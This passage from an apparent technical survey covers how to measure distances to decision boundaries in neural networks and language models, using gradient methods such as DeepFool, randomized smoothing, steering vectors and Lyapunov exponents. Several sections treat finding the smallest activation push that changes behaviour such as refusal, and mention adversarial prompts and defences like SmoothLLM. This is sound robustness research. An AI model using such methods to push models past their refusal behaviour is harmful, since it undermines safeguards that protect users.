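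A state that is stable in the long run can still amplify small disturbances over short periods. In *Subcritical axisymmetric solutions in rotor-stator flow*, Gesla, Duguet and colleagues (2023) studied fluid between a spinning disc and a fixed one. The square of a small disturbance's size grew by more than twelve orders of magnitude in under 20 time units before it began to shrink. Growth like this can carry a tiny disturbance into chaos even at flow speeds where the smooth state is formally stable. In a network, only the disturbance's behaviour over a few dozen layers matters.

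A researcher could imitate the tracking step by bisecting at layer 12, running the resulting pair of states on to layer 16, and bisecting again between the two states there. This would give a chain of near-boundary states through the network. But a state interpolated at layer 16 may not be reachable from any state at layer 12.

Tracking an edge through generated text is harder because tokens are discrete. Under greedy decoding, the replies from two neighbouring activations are identical until the first token that differs. After that, the model is processing two different texts, and the difference between tokens such as "I" and "The" cannot be halved.

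Skufca and colleagues concluded that a path through the edge they studied crosses it infinitely many times, because the edge folds at every scale. Because a typical network has finite depth, its first-token score is smooth enough to cross zero only a finite number of times along a straight path, unless it is zero throughout. A sufficiently fine grid would therefore find every crossing. Crossings are harder to find with scores for whole replies, since two neighbouring states can diverge at each new token.

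## Computing the smallest change that crosses the boundary

Bisection finds where a chosen path crosses the boundary, but the distance to that crossing is only an upper limit on the margin. To find the shortest route, a researcher also needs the direction in which the score changes fastest. The gradient gives this direction. It lists the score's derivative with respect to each number in the activation, and one backward pass through the network computes it. Most of the mathematics comes from work in the 2010s on image classifiers, whose labels often flipped after changes too small for a person to see.

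### Flat boundaries

For a linear score, $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$, the margin $|s|/\|w\|$ comes from a short calculation. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so a change that reaches the boundary must satisfy $w \cdot \delta = -s$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta|$ cannot exceed $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$. It follows that

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{|s|}{\|w\|}, \qquad\text{with equality for}\qquad \delta^* = -\frac{s}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

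If $w = (3, 4)$ and a state's score is 10, the boundary is $10/5 = 2$ units away, because $w$ has length 5. The shortest change that reaches it is $(-1.2, -1.6)$. Changing only the first number would require lowering it by 3.33.

In a language model, this formula is exact at the end of the network, where the logits are a linear function of the last activation (after its final rescaling). If tokens $i$ and $j$ have logits $z_i$ and $z_j$ and weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, the distance to the boundary between them is $|z_i - z_j| / \|w_i - w_j\|$. The nearest boundary may not be with the token that has the second-highest logit. If that token's logit is 3 below the top token's and their weights are 1 unit apart, the boundary is at distance 3. A third token whose logit is 4 below the top token's, but whose weights are 2 units from the top token's, has a boundary at distance 2. *Beyond Confidence* (2026)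 bases a stability measure on how far the last activation can move before the next-token probabilities change too much.

The gap between the top two tokens predicts real flips quite well. Compressing a model to save memory slightly changes its logits. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) used a first-order calculation from this gap to predict how often the top token would change. The median ratio of measured to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09, depending on the text.

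### Curved boundaries and DeepFool

At earlier layers the score is not linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, handle this by treating the score as linear near the current point, stepping to where that approximation reaches zero, and repeating until the label changes:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i - \frac{s(h_i)}{\|\nabla s(h_i)\|^2}\,\nabla s(h_i)$$

Here is the method on a toy classifier with two inputs and the score $s(x, y) = x^2 - y$, starting from $(2, 0)$.

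| Steps taken | State | Score | Gradient | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | (4, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.059, 0.235) | 0.886 | (2.118, −1) | 0.970 |
| 2 | (0.717, 0.397) | 0.117 | (1.434, −1) | 1.343 |
| 3 | (0.662, 0.435) | 0.003 | (1.324, −1) | 1.407 |

The score approaches zero without changing sign, so DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2%. That gives a score of −0.04 and a total length of 1.435. The nearest point of the boundary is $(0.835, 0.697)$, at a distance of 1.358, so DeepFool's change is about 6% too long. The DeepFool paper acknowledges that the method is greedy and may miss the minimum. But the change it finds crosses the boundary, so its length is a valid upper limit on the margin.

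The first linear estimate can be too short or too long. Here it is 0.970, which is too short, but from the point $(1, 3)$ on the other side of the same boundary it is 0.89, when the true distance is 0.70.

On image networks, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. For GoogLeNet, the average change was 0.19% of the length of the image vector. The earlier fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, needed changes about 25 times as large on the same network. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on altered images and measured its robustness, the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of retraining and missed an initial loss of robustness.

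### Linear estimates on a plateau

The plateaus described in the previous section are a serious problem for this approach, because the gradient there is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary. Consider the one-dimensional score $s(x) = \tanh(5(1 - x))$, which is nearly flat around $x = 0$ and crosses zero at $x = 1$. At $x = 0$ the score is 0.9999 and the slope is −0.0009, so the linear estimate of the distance is about 1,100, while the true distance is 1. A sensible remedy is to keep the gradient's direction, ignore the predicted length, and find the crossing along that direction with a grid and bisection. The direction may still be poor if the score curves a lot along the way.

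Small disturbances in language models behave linearly. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed them through a model's layers and found that their later size grew as the starting size to the power 0.993, where exact proportionality would give 1. This held until the disturbances were so small that 16-bit rounding swamped them. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) disturbed activations in GPT-2 and compared how well the gradient and the disturbance's length predicted the change in the model's loss. The gradient was generally the better predictor, especially at later layers and for small disturbances, while length alone correlated only weakly with the change. Neither result shows that the linear estimate holds all the way to a boundary.

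A radius estimated by dividing the token margin by a measure of sensitivity can overstate how far a state can move before a token flips. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) estimated this radius for each state in models that produce text by gradually removing noise from vectors. Of 198 disturbances along the gradient that were shorter than the radius, 27 still flipped tokens, so I would not treat a radius obtained this way as a safe distance.

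### Why random noise does so little

A state can be very close to a boundary and still stay on the same side after a large random push. Let $u$ be a random vector of length one in $d$ dimensions, with all directions equally likely. The squares of its $d$ components sum to 1, so its squared component along the normal (the direction at right angles to the boundary) averages $1/d$. A push of length $t$ along $u$ typically moves the state only $t/\sqrt{d}$ towards or away from a flat boundary. With $d = 4{,}096$, the push has to be about 64 times as long as the margin (the state's distance from the boundary) for this typical movement to equal the margin.

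That figure is a typical scale rather than a threshold. Even if the researcher tries both $u$ and $-u$, only about a third of random directions cross the boundary within 64 margins, and the median distance is about 95 margins.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the scaling under stated conditions. They considered the smallest label-changing push within a random subspace of dimension $m$, where $m = 1$ is a single random direction. For linear classifiers, this push is $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin, up to constants, with high probability. For curved boundaries, they assume that the boundary between each relevant pair of classes is smooth and nearly flat. They measure its curvature $\kappa$ by fitting balls against it from either side without crossing it, and taking one over the radius of the ball at the tightest spot. If $r$ is the margin, the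 proof requires

$$\kappa r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and depends on $m$ and on the probability of failure one accepts. This is a very strict condition for a single direction. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\zeta = 1$, the ball's radius would have to be at least 20,480 times the margin, and for a guarantee that holds 80% of the time $\zeta$ is more than 1,000.

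The scaling can hold without the proof's condition, and it held in Fawzi and colleagues' tests. On four combinations of image network and dataset, the predicted and measured pushes agreed to within 10% on average, for subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. They did not compute $\kappa$, which is difficult in high dimensions, but two-dimensional slices of the networks' boundaries looked almost flat. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) covers other kinds of random noise.

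The subspace result also shows that a search needs only a few dimensions. Within 41 random dimensions out of 4,096, the smallest change that reaches a flat boundary is about ten times the margin.

Language models show the same contrast between random and chosen directions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-4B along a direction that makes it decline to answer, and along random directions as a control. The random directions had a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 with the chosen one, consistent with the typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the model's 2,560 dimensions. Pushing along them had no clear systematic effect on how often the model declined, although this control used a single generation run. Such a control is good evidence that the choice of direction matters. But random pushes would mostly fail even if a boundary were close, so their failure is poor evidence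 that the model is far from one.

Defences can also improve the typical case without improving the worst case. The arithmetic in a language model varies slightly with how many requests the hardware processes together, and these rounding differences occasionally flip a token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) trained models to keep a wider gap between the top token and the alternatives. This reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Training did not reduce the largest disturbance the hardware can cause, so any token with a gap smaller than that could still flip.

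### Guarantees from added noise

DeepFool can show that a crossing exists at some distance, but it cannot show that there is none closer. Randomised smoothing provides that second kind of result, for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its answer cannot change within the radius

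$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the most common class under noise, $p_B$ is the runner-up's probability, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The proof relies on the fact that, among all classifiers that give class A on 90% of the noisy copies, the easiest to flip with a given push has a flat boundary at right angles to that push. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the near side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64. A push of that length puts the state on the boundary, where the noisy copies split evenly. No other classifier with the same 90% flips under a shorter push, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network. When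 the classifier is linear, $R$ equals the true margin $|s|/\|w\|$.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original classifier could still have a boundary very close to the state, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to keep using the noisy vote.

It also takes a lot of computation, because the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. If all the noisy copies agree, 100 copies are enough to certify a radius of only $1.5\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 are enough for about $3.8\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, which took 110 seconds per image. Using a network trained on noisy images, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%, they certified 49% of the images as correctly labelled within a radius of 0.5.

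The same formula certifies only a small radius for activations. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about $64\sigma$. If the model behaved the same way 90% of the time under noise half as long as the activation, the certified radius would be 1% of the activation's length. Certifying a radius of 5% at the same 90% rate would require noise two and a half times as long as the activation, which would probably destroy the output.

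Researchers can also derive bounds from the network's equations, but so far only on a small scale. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) computes such bounds for individual attention heads (the separate units in an attention step) in GPT-2 small, under disturbances of 0.1% to 5% of each token vector's length.

### Choosing a norm and a layer

The distance to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure the change. For an image, a norm can approximate how noticeable a change is to a person. People don't see activations, so the choice of norm is less obvious. In the example with $w = (3, 4)$ and a score of 10, the Euclidean distance is 2. If the norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, the distance is $10/(3+4) \approx 1.43$, and if it is the sum of the absolute changes, the distance is $10/4 = 2.5$.

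One reasonable option is to measure a change relative to how much real activations vary in its direction. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the distance to a flat boundary becomes $|s|/\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, which is the absolute score divided by the score's standard deviation over real activations. If the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the score's standard deviation is 9.2 and the boundary is 1.08 standard deviations away. This distance suits questions about ordinary variation. It would be misleading if the concern were someone editing activations directly, since an editor can push in directions where activations from real text vary little.

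The most common way to measure the size of a change is to divide its length by the length of the activation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) did this when switching models from English to Chinese. Many of the settings that worked made fairly modest changes by this measure, and larger changes more often produced unstable text. Comparisons between models depend on this scaling because typical activation lengths differed by a factor of more than 500 across the models in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

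However, relative size can mislead within a single model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) steered one transformer towards refusal at the attention output, which had a typical length of 0.79, and at the residual stream, which had a typical length of 22.0. The same relative push was therefore about 28 times as large in absolute terms in the residual stream. The two sites seemed to tolerate very different ranges of steering, but the difference disappeared when the pushes had the same absolute size and direction.

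A change of the same absolute size can have different effects at different layers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) pushed activations in 72 cases towards those from a clean version of the input, by the same distance at every layer. The answer's score improved by an average of 0.023 at layer 40, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. The smallest margin across several layers is therefore more informative than the margin at a single layer chosen for convenience.

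### Small edits to text and small edits to activations

A tiny change to a prompt can cause a large change in activation space. *Latent Undertow* (2026) introduced single typos by replacing a letter with its keyboard neighbour, then measured the activation at the affected token. The activation's length hardly changed, but the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average across three models, which moved it by 73% to 94% of its own length. In Jones's model, the gap between the average philosophical and neutral activations was only about 4% of a typical length. People often make typos without turning answers into refusals, so here too the length of a change predicts its effect poorly.

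The reverse problem is that a small edit to an activation may produce a state that no prompt can. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this almost always happens. A model with a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, which produce finitely many points in a continuous activation space. For a prompt to be able to reproduce a steered activation, the steering vector would have to move the original activation exactly onto another of these points. The probability of this is zero for a model with randomly initialised weights, and it remains zero after ordinary training. The proof also covers difference-in-means vectors.

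They then tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. The method tests every vocabulary token at each position for a match. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model behaved normally on it.

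The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns exact equality. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would also produce a state that no prompt matches exactly, but nobody would call that state unnatural. The important question for a boundary is whether some prompt produces a nearby state, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. The theorem also doesn't rule out a prompt that causes the same behaviour through a different internal state. A small margin in activation space is therefore a reason to look for prompts that cross the boundary, but it doesn't show that any exist.

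SmoothLLM, a defence against adversarial prompts, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the replies. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a probabilistic guarantee for this defence based on the number of altered characters, which has no simple conversion to a distance between activations.

### Behaviour that takes many tokens

An image classifier gives one label, but a language model's refusal or lie spans a whole reply. Gradient methods work on a first-token score or the log-probability of a fixed reply, such as a particular refusal, but not directly on the label of a generated reply, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) argues that earlier studies of language models' decision boundaries mostly dealt with specially designed classification tasks and left open-ended generation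 unsolved.

The size of a change also depends on how many positions it covers. Adding a vector of length 2 at one position is a change of length 2, but adding it at 100 positions is a joint change of length $2\sqrt{100} = 20$.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to generated text by adding a classifier that assigns each complete output to a class. The guarantee then covers the class, not the wording. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the standard method needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input and each sample is a full reply. At 200 tokens per reply, 100,000 samples come to 20 million tokens for a single state. The paper works out how the certified radius depends on the number of samples, so that a user can accept a smaller radius for less computation.

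It takes less computation to fix the direction and look for the smallest push that changes how often a behaviour occurs. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) does this with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of simpler components. For each direction, the researchers generated replies to 100 prompts at steering strengths from 0 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They excluded replies that had collapsed into repetition or nonsense, because these could distort the rate. They tested no strengths between 10 and 20, so a recorded value of 20 means the threshold lay somewhere in that range. If no tested strength was enough, they recorded the threshold as greater than 20 instead of treating the direction as having no effect.

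## Using stretching between layers to find the boundary

If two almost identical states lead to clearly different outputs, the network must stretch the difference between them somewhere. Researchers can therefore look for boundaries by measuring where a network stretches small differences the most. This method doesn't require a second state to search towards or a behaviour score. It has produced maps of small classifiers, but recent theorems show that a boundary can exist without unusual stretching and that strong stretching can occur away from any boundary.

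### The Jacobian and the Lyapunov exponent

Treat each layer as one step in time, so that layer $i$ turns the state $h_i$ into $h_{i+1}$. The layer's Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. After $k$ layers, a small change $\delta_0$ to the starting state becomes approximately

$$\delta_k \approx J\,\delta_0, \qquad J = J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0$$

The matrix $J$ turns a tiny sphere of possible changes into an ellipsoid. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes divided by the radius of the sphere, so $\sigma_1$ is the greatest stretching in any direction. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent expresses it as an average rate per layer:

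$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\ln \sigma_1$$

If 12 layers stretch the most sensitive direction a thousandfold, the exponent is $\ln(1000)/12 = 0.58$, which corresponds to an average stretch of 1.8 times per layer. A negative exponent means every small difference shrinks.

Suppose two states start a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and finish a distance $\Delta$ apart. Each small step along the straight line between the starting states moves the output by at most $\sigma_1$ times the length of the step, so $\sigma_1$ must be at least $\Delta/\varepsilon$ somewhere on that line. If the states start 0.01 apart and finish 5 apart, then at some point between them the network stretches a small change at least 500-fold.

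The argument depends on $\Delta$ being large. If the score passes gradually from slightly positive to slightly negative, the label flips but the outputs barely differ, and the network may not stretch anything more than usual.

### Saddle points and separatrices

The link between stretching and boundaries comes from systems that apply the same rule indefinitely. Such a system may have several attractors, which are states or cycles that nearby states approach. A separatrix is the surface that divides the starting states that lead to one attractor from those that lead to another.

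Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for these divisions in recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves. They searched for saddle points, which are resting states that attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others. When a saddle has only one repelling direction, states from a large region move towards it and then on to one of two attractors, depending on which side they arrive on.

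A simulation run forwards or backwards will not settle on a saddle. The researchers instead minimised $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|F(x)\|^2$, where $F(x)$ is the velocity at state $x$, because $q$ is zero at every resting point, stable or not. They illustrated the method with a system of two variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_2$$

The system has attractors at $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and a saddle at the origin. The Jacobian of the velocity at the origin has eigenvalues 0.37 and −1.37, so small differences grow along the direction $(1, 0.37)$ and shrink along $(1, -1.37)$. The separatrix passes through the origin along $(1, -1.37)$.

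Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A brief input pulse could set each bit. They found 26 resting points: eight attractors, one for each combination of bits; 16 saddles with one repelling direction each; and two points with four repelling directions each. As they strengthened a pulse that flips one bit, the network's path passed closer and closer to a saddle before switching to the new memory.

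Saddles are only isolated points on a separatrix. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, trained a second network to compute a function $\psi$ that is zero on the whole surface. They required $\psi$ to grow at a constant exponential rate along every path:

$$\psi(x(t)) = \psi(x(0))\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

A state on the separatrix never reaches an attractor, so $\psi$ cannot keep growing there and must be zero. For the system $\dot{x} = x - x^3$, which has attractors at −1 and 1, one solution is $\psi = x/\sqrt{|1 - x^2|}$. Like a behaviour score, it changes sign at the boundary: it is negative for $x < 0$, zero at $x = 0$ and positive for $x > 0$.

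Dabholkar and Barak tested the method on a recurrent network of 64 units. They drew random curves between its two attractors and used simulation to find where each curve crossed the separatrix, and the crossings closely matched the zeros of $\psi$. They also used $\psi$ to search for the smallest push across the separatrix, which was shorter than a push aimed straight at the other attractor. Steering vectors built from a difference in means have the same weakness as the direct push, since they point toward the average state of the other regime rather than the nearest part of the boundary.

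One problem is that a function that is zero throughout a basin also satisfies the growth equation. Dabholkar and Barak added a penalty to discourage such solutions, but they have no guarantee linking the accuracy of $\psi$ to the accuracy of the boundary.

### Ridges along decision boundaries

An ordinary classifier applies a different rule at each layer and stops after the last one, so it has no saddle of this kind. Researchers can still map its finite-time exponents. Storm, Linander and colleagues did this in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) for small networks that classified points in a plane, where the two classes met along a circle. In narrow, deep networks, the largest exponents formed a sharp ridge along the circle, and the direction of greatest stretching ran straight across it.

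Adding layers sharpened the ridge, but the total stretching on it eventually levelled off. Training only requires the network to give clearly different outputs to neighbouring examples on opposite sides of the boundary, so further stretching brings no benefit.

Widening the layers made the ridges fade. The researchers suggest that a wide network can map its inputs into so many dimensions that the final layer can separate them with a flat boundary. To test this, they left the hidden weights random and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the network grew wider, as the explanation predicts, although training every layer still gave better results.

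They also studied a handwritten-digit classifier with 16 hidden layers of 20 units. Error rates were higher for images with larger exponents, and an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about those images. The exponent rose near the boundary and fell beyond it along a path that altered a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. This is weaker evidence than the map of the circle, because it consists of one path and averages over images.

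Janiak and colleagues found steeper jumps between plateaus in larger models, so the small networks are a poor guide to whether language models have ridges. The effect of width in those networks might suggest that language models have none, because their activations have thousands of dimensions.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) maps exponents in networks that use a continuous flow instead of separate layers and that separate two interlocking crescents of points. The ridge of high exponents followed the decision boundary closely but did not fully overlap it, because the exponents were calculated for the flow without the final linear layer. In one network, differences near the boundary grew in one direction and shrank in the other, as they do near a saddle, while in another network they grew in every direction.

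Kuehn and Wöhrer then penalised large exponents during training. Penalising them over the whole flow lowered the exponents almost everywhere but left the class regions nearly unchanged, because the final layer compensated. Penalising them over only the first fifth of the flow removed part of the ridge and widened the band of uncertain predictions, while accuracy stayed about the same. The height of a ridge therefore depends on how a network produces its boundary, and two networks with almost the same boundary can have very different exponents.

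### Boundaries without ridges

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when a ridge must appear. They start with two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Let $r$ be the signed distance from that surface, and let $\alpha$ be the distance between the centres divided by $\sigma^2$. The correct probability of the second class, and its rate of change across the boundary, are

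$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha r}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dr} = \alpha\,p(1-p) = \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

The function $\operatorname{sech}^2$ is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1 at zero. A classifier that has learned the correct probabilities therefore has a ridge exactly on the boundary, provided the researcher measures stretching at the output probability.

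One step earlier, at the logits, whether the boundary has a ridge depends on the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. The logit that minimises it here is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha r$. This is a straight line with slope $\alpha$ everywhere, so the boundary has no ridge. If the classifier instead minimises the squared difference between its logit and a label of −1 or 1, the best logit is $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$, which has a ridge at the boundary.

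The table shows the amount of stretching when $\alpha = 4$. All three columns describe classifiers with the same boundary.

| Distance from the boundary | Probability | Logit, cross-entropy | Logit, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 4.00 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 4.00 | 0.14 |

First-token scores such as Foo and Lee's are differences in log-probability, so they behave like the cross-entropy logit. In this Gaussian setting, the probability of a refusal would have a ridge at the boundary, but the score would not. Real prompts don't form two round clusters, and the plateaus in language models show that training can produce flat regions with steep jumps between them. The theorem doesn't require such jumps, though, so a researcher has to measure whether a given boundary has one.

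With three or more classes, even the stretching of the output probability may not peak at the boundary. Panahi and colleagues placed three Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two of them, both classes have the same probability $a$ and the third has $1 - 2a$. Stretching peaks at the boundary when $a$ is above 0.379. Below that value, it has a local minimum there, although the direction of greatest stretching still points straight across the boundary.

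The minimum occurs because a third class is nearly tied with the other two. In this model, stretching is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ lists the three probabilities. At a boundary point with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, that eigenvalue is 0.35. Away from the boundary, where the probabilities are about 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28, it rises to 0.38 because most of the probability is now split between the first and third classes. Small networks trained on samples from these clouds showed both the minimum and the maximum where the theorem predicts them.

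Language models choose among far more than three tokens. If the two leading classes tie and many others each have a small share of the remaining probability, the general formula in *Dynamics to decision* gives a threshold of about 0.28. This is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes that the class centres are all equally far apart. Equal spacing requires nearly as many dimensions as classes, but Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 dimensions and 151,936 tokens.

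### Stretching that the output ignores

Measuring the exponent at a hidden layer adds a further complication, because the output may not depend on everything the layer computes. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden numbers:

$$h = \big(\tanh x_1,\ \tanh(2(x_1 - 1))\big), \qquad \text{logit} = \tanh x_1$$

The total stretching is 1.01 at the boundary, $x_1 = 0$. It rises to 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$ because the second number changes quickly there. The logit doesn't depend on that number, so the strongest stretching is unrelated to the decision.

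One solution is to measure stretching only along the direction of the readout weights. This measure falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.42 at $x_1 = 1$, as it should. But it equals the length of the logit's gradient divided by the length of the readout weights. DeepFool also uses the gradient's length, dividing the absolute value of the logit by it to get the linear distance estimate for its first step, so this correction makes the method much more like the gradient methods of the previous section.

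Panahi and colleagues also trained a small network on the two crescents. For 19.2% of the test points they assessed, hidden stretching was greater than at the nearest point of the boundary. Further training with a penalty on irrelevant stretching reduced this share to 0.12% and barely changed accuracy. High hidden stretching was a fairly good sign of the boundary in the ordinary network, but a network can classify about as well without the irrelevant stretching.

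A ridge is most informative when a researcher measures the probability of one of two behaviours and the behaviour score changes sign across the ridge. A large exponent at a hidden layer only justifies testing the score there. A missing ridge is weak evidence that there is no boundary, especially when the measurement uses logits or several outputs are nearly tied.

### Measurements in transformers

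*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. It summarises their singular values by effective rank, a count of directions that gives more weight to those with larger singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, but if one is three times the other, the effective rank is 1.4.

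The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone but 6.7 for all 32 layers together, so small changes at the start reach the end mainly through about seven of 4,096 directions. In OLMo, the effective rank was about 326 with random weights and about 42 after training, which shows that training creates most of this bottleneck.

The bottleneck helps explain why random pushes have so little effect, because on average only 0.2% of a random push's squared length lies in any seven chosen directions. But the bottleneck's seven directions are the ones with the greatest immediate effect, and the shortest route from a plateau to a behavioural boundary may run in a direction that has almost no effect at first.

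Eigenvalues, which are enough to assess stability over unlimited time, are a poor guide to stretching over a few layers. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so applying this matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector. But applying it once turns $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$. Fernando and Guitchounts removed this kind of one-way amplification from Llama's Jacobians while keeping the eigenvalues the same. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so most of the bottleneck comes from structure not captured by the eigenvalues.

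In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured how stretching changed during training, using saved checkpoints of two small Pythia models with 6 and 12 layers, and eight prompts of 16 tokens. For each layer, Farid took the logarithm of the greatest stretching and subtracted the growth in the length of the residual stream. Averaged over layers, this measure rose during training from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one.

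The exponent for the whole network changed far less, rising from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most. Together, the layers of the trained 12-layer model multiplied a small difference by about a thousand, but they would have multiplied it by tens of trillions if those directions had lined up.

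Adding up each layer's greatest stretching can therefore greatly exaggerate sensitivity, so a boundary search needs the Jacobian $J$ of the whole block of layers. If only $\sigma_1$ matters, there is no need to compute the full matrix. Farid used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $J$ and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction that $J$ stretches most.

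Neither study compared stretching at a behavioural boundary with stretching elsewhere. Finlayson and colleagues came closest. They found bands of high stretching between basins, including between the basins for English and Chinese text. They measured stretching only along a chosen circle, so their measure can be low even where $\sigma_1$ is high, if the strongest stretching is in another direction.

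### Competing tokens in a feedback loop

The feedback loop that Jones studied provides a clearer link between sensitivity and competing outputs. The loop feeds back a probability-weighted average of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. For a model that uses the same embeddings at its input and output, the derivative of one trip round the loop is

$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J$$

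Here $T$ is the temperature and $J$ is the Jacobian of the network from its input to its final hidden state. The matrix $\Sigma_p$ is a covariance: it measures how widely the embeddings of the possible next tokens vary, with each token weighted by its probability. If only two tokens are possible, with embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$ and probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$, it becomes

$$\Sigma_p = p(1-p)\,(e_1 - e_2)(e_1 - e_2)^\top$$

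The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has 99% of the probability. When tokens with different embeddings are nearly tied, a small change in the hidden state can therefore move the next input a long way. The same factor produces the ridge at the output probability in the two-class theorem.

Jones proved that above a certain temperature the loop draws all states towards a single one, which removes this sensitivity. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, that temperature is more than a thousand times the highest at which the unsteered loop was chaotic, so the bound is very loose.

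To find out how steering makes the loop chaotic, Jones split the growth of small differences into a part from the network and a part from the readout, which applies the softmax and averages the embeddings. Jones then compared the chaotic runs with almost unsteered runs at the same temperature. On average, the readout stretched relative differences about 13 times as much per step in the chaotic runs as in the almost unsteered ones, while the network's contribution was nearly the same in both.

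A second test evaluated the steered and unsteered models at the same recorded states, then combined the readout of each with the network of the other. The steered readout with the unsteered network raised the growth per step by a factor of about 2.2, whereas the unsteered readout with the steered network lowered it by about 40%. In this model, steering adds divergence mainly by increasing competition between tokens. The result is less certain for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the readout's estimated effect was smaller and its 95% interval included zero.

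In the loop, too, stretching at individual steps is misleading. An estimate built from the greatest stretching at each step predicted growth in every run, including those that settled into repeating text. In a sample of 24 runs, estimates from single steps or blocks of up to four steps had the correct sign in 13. Estimates from blocks of 16 steps had the correct sign in 22, because they account for how the stretched directions line up.

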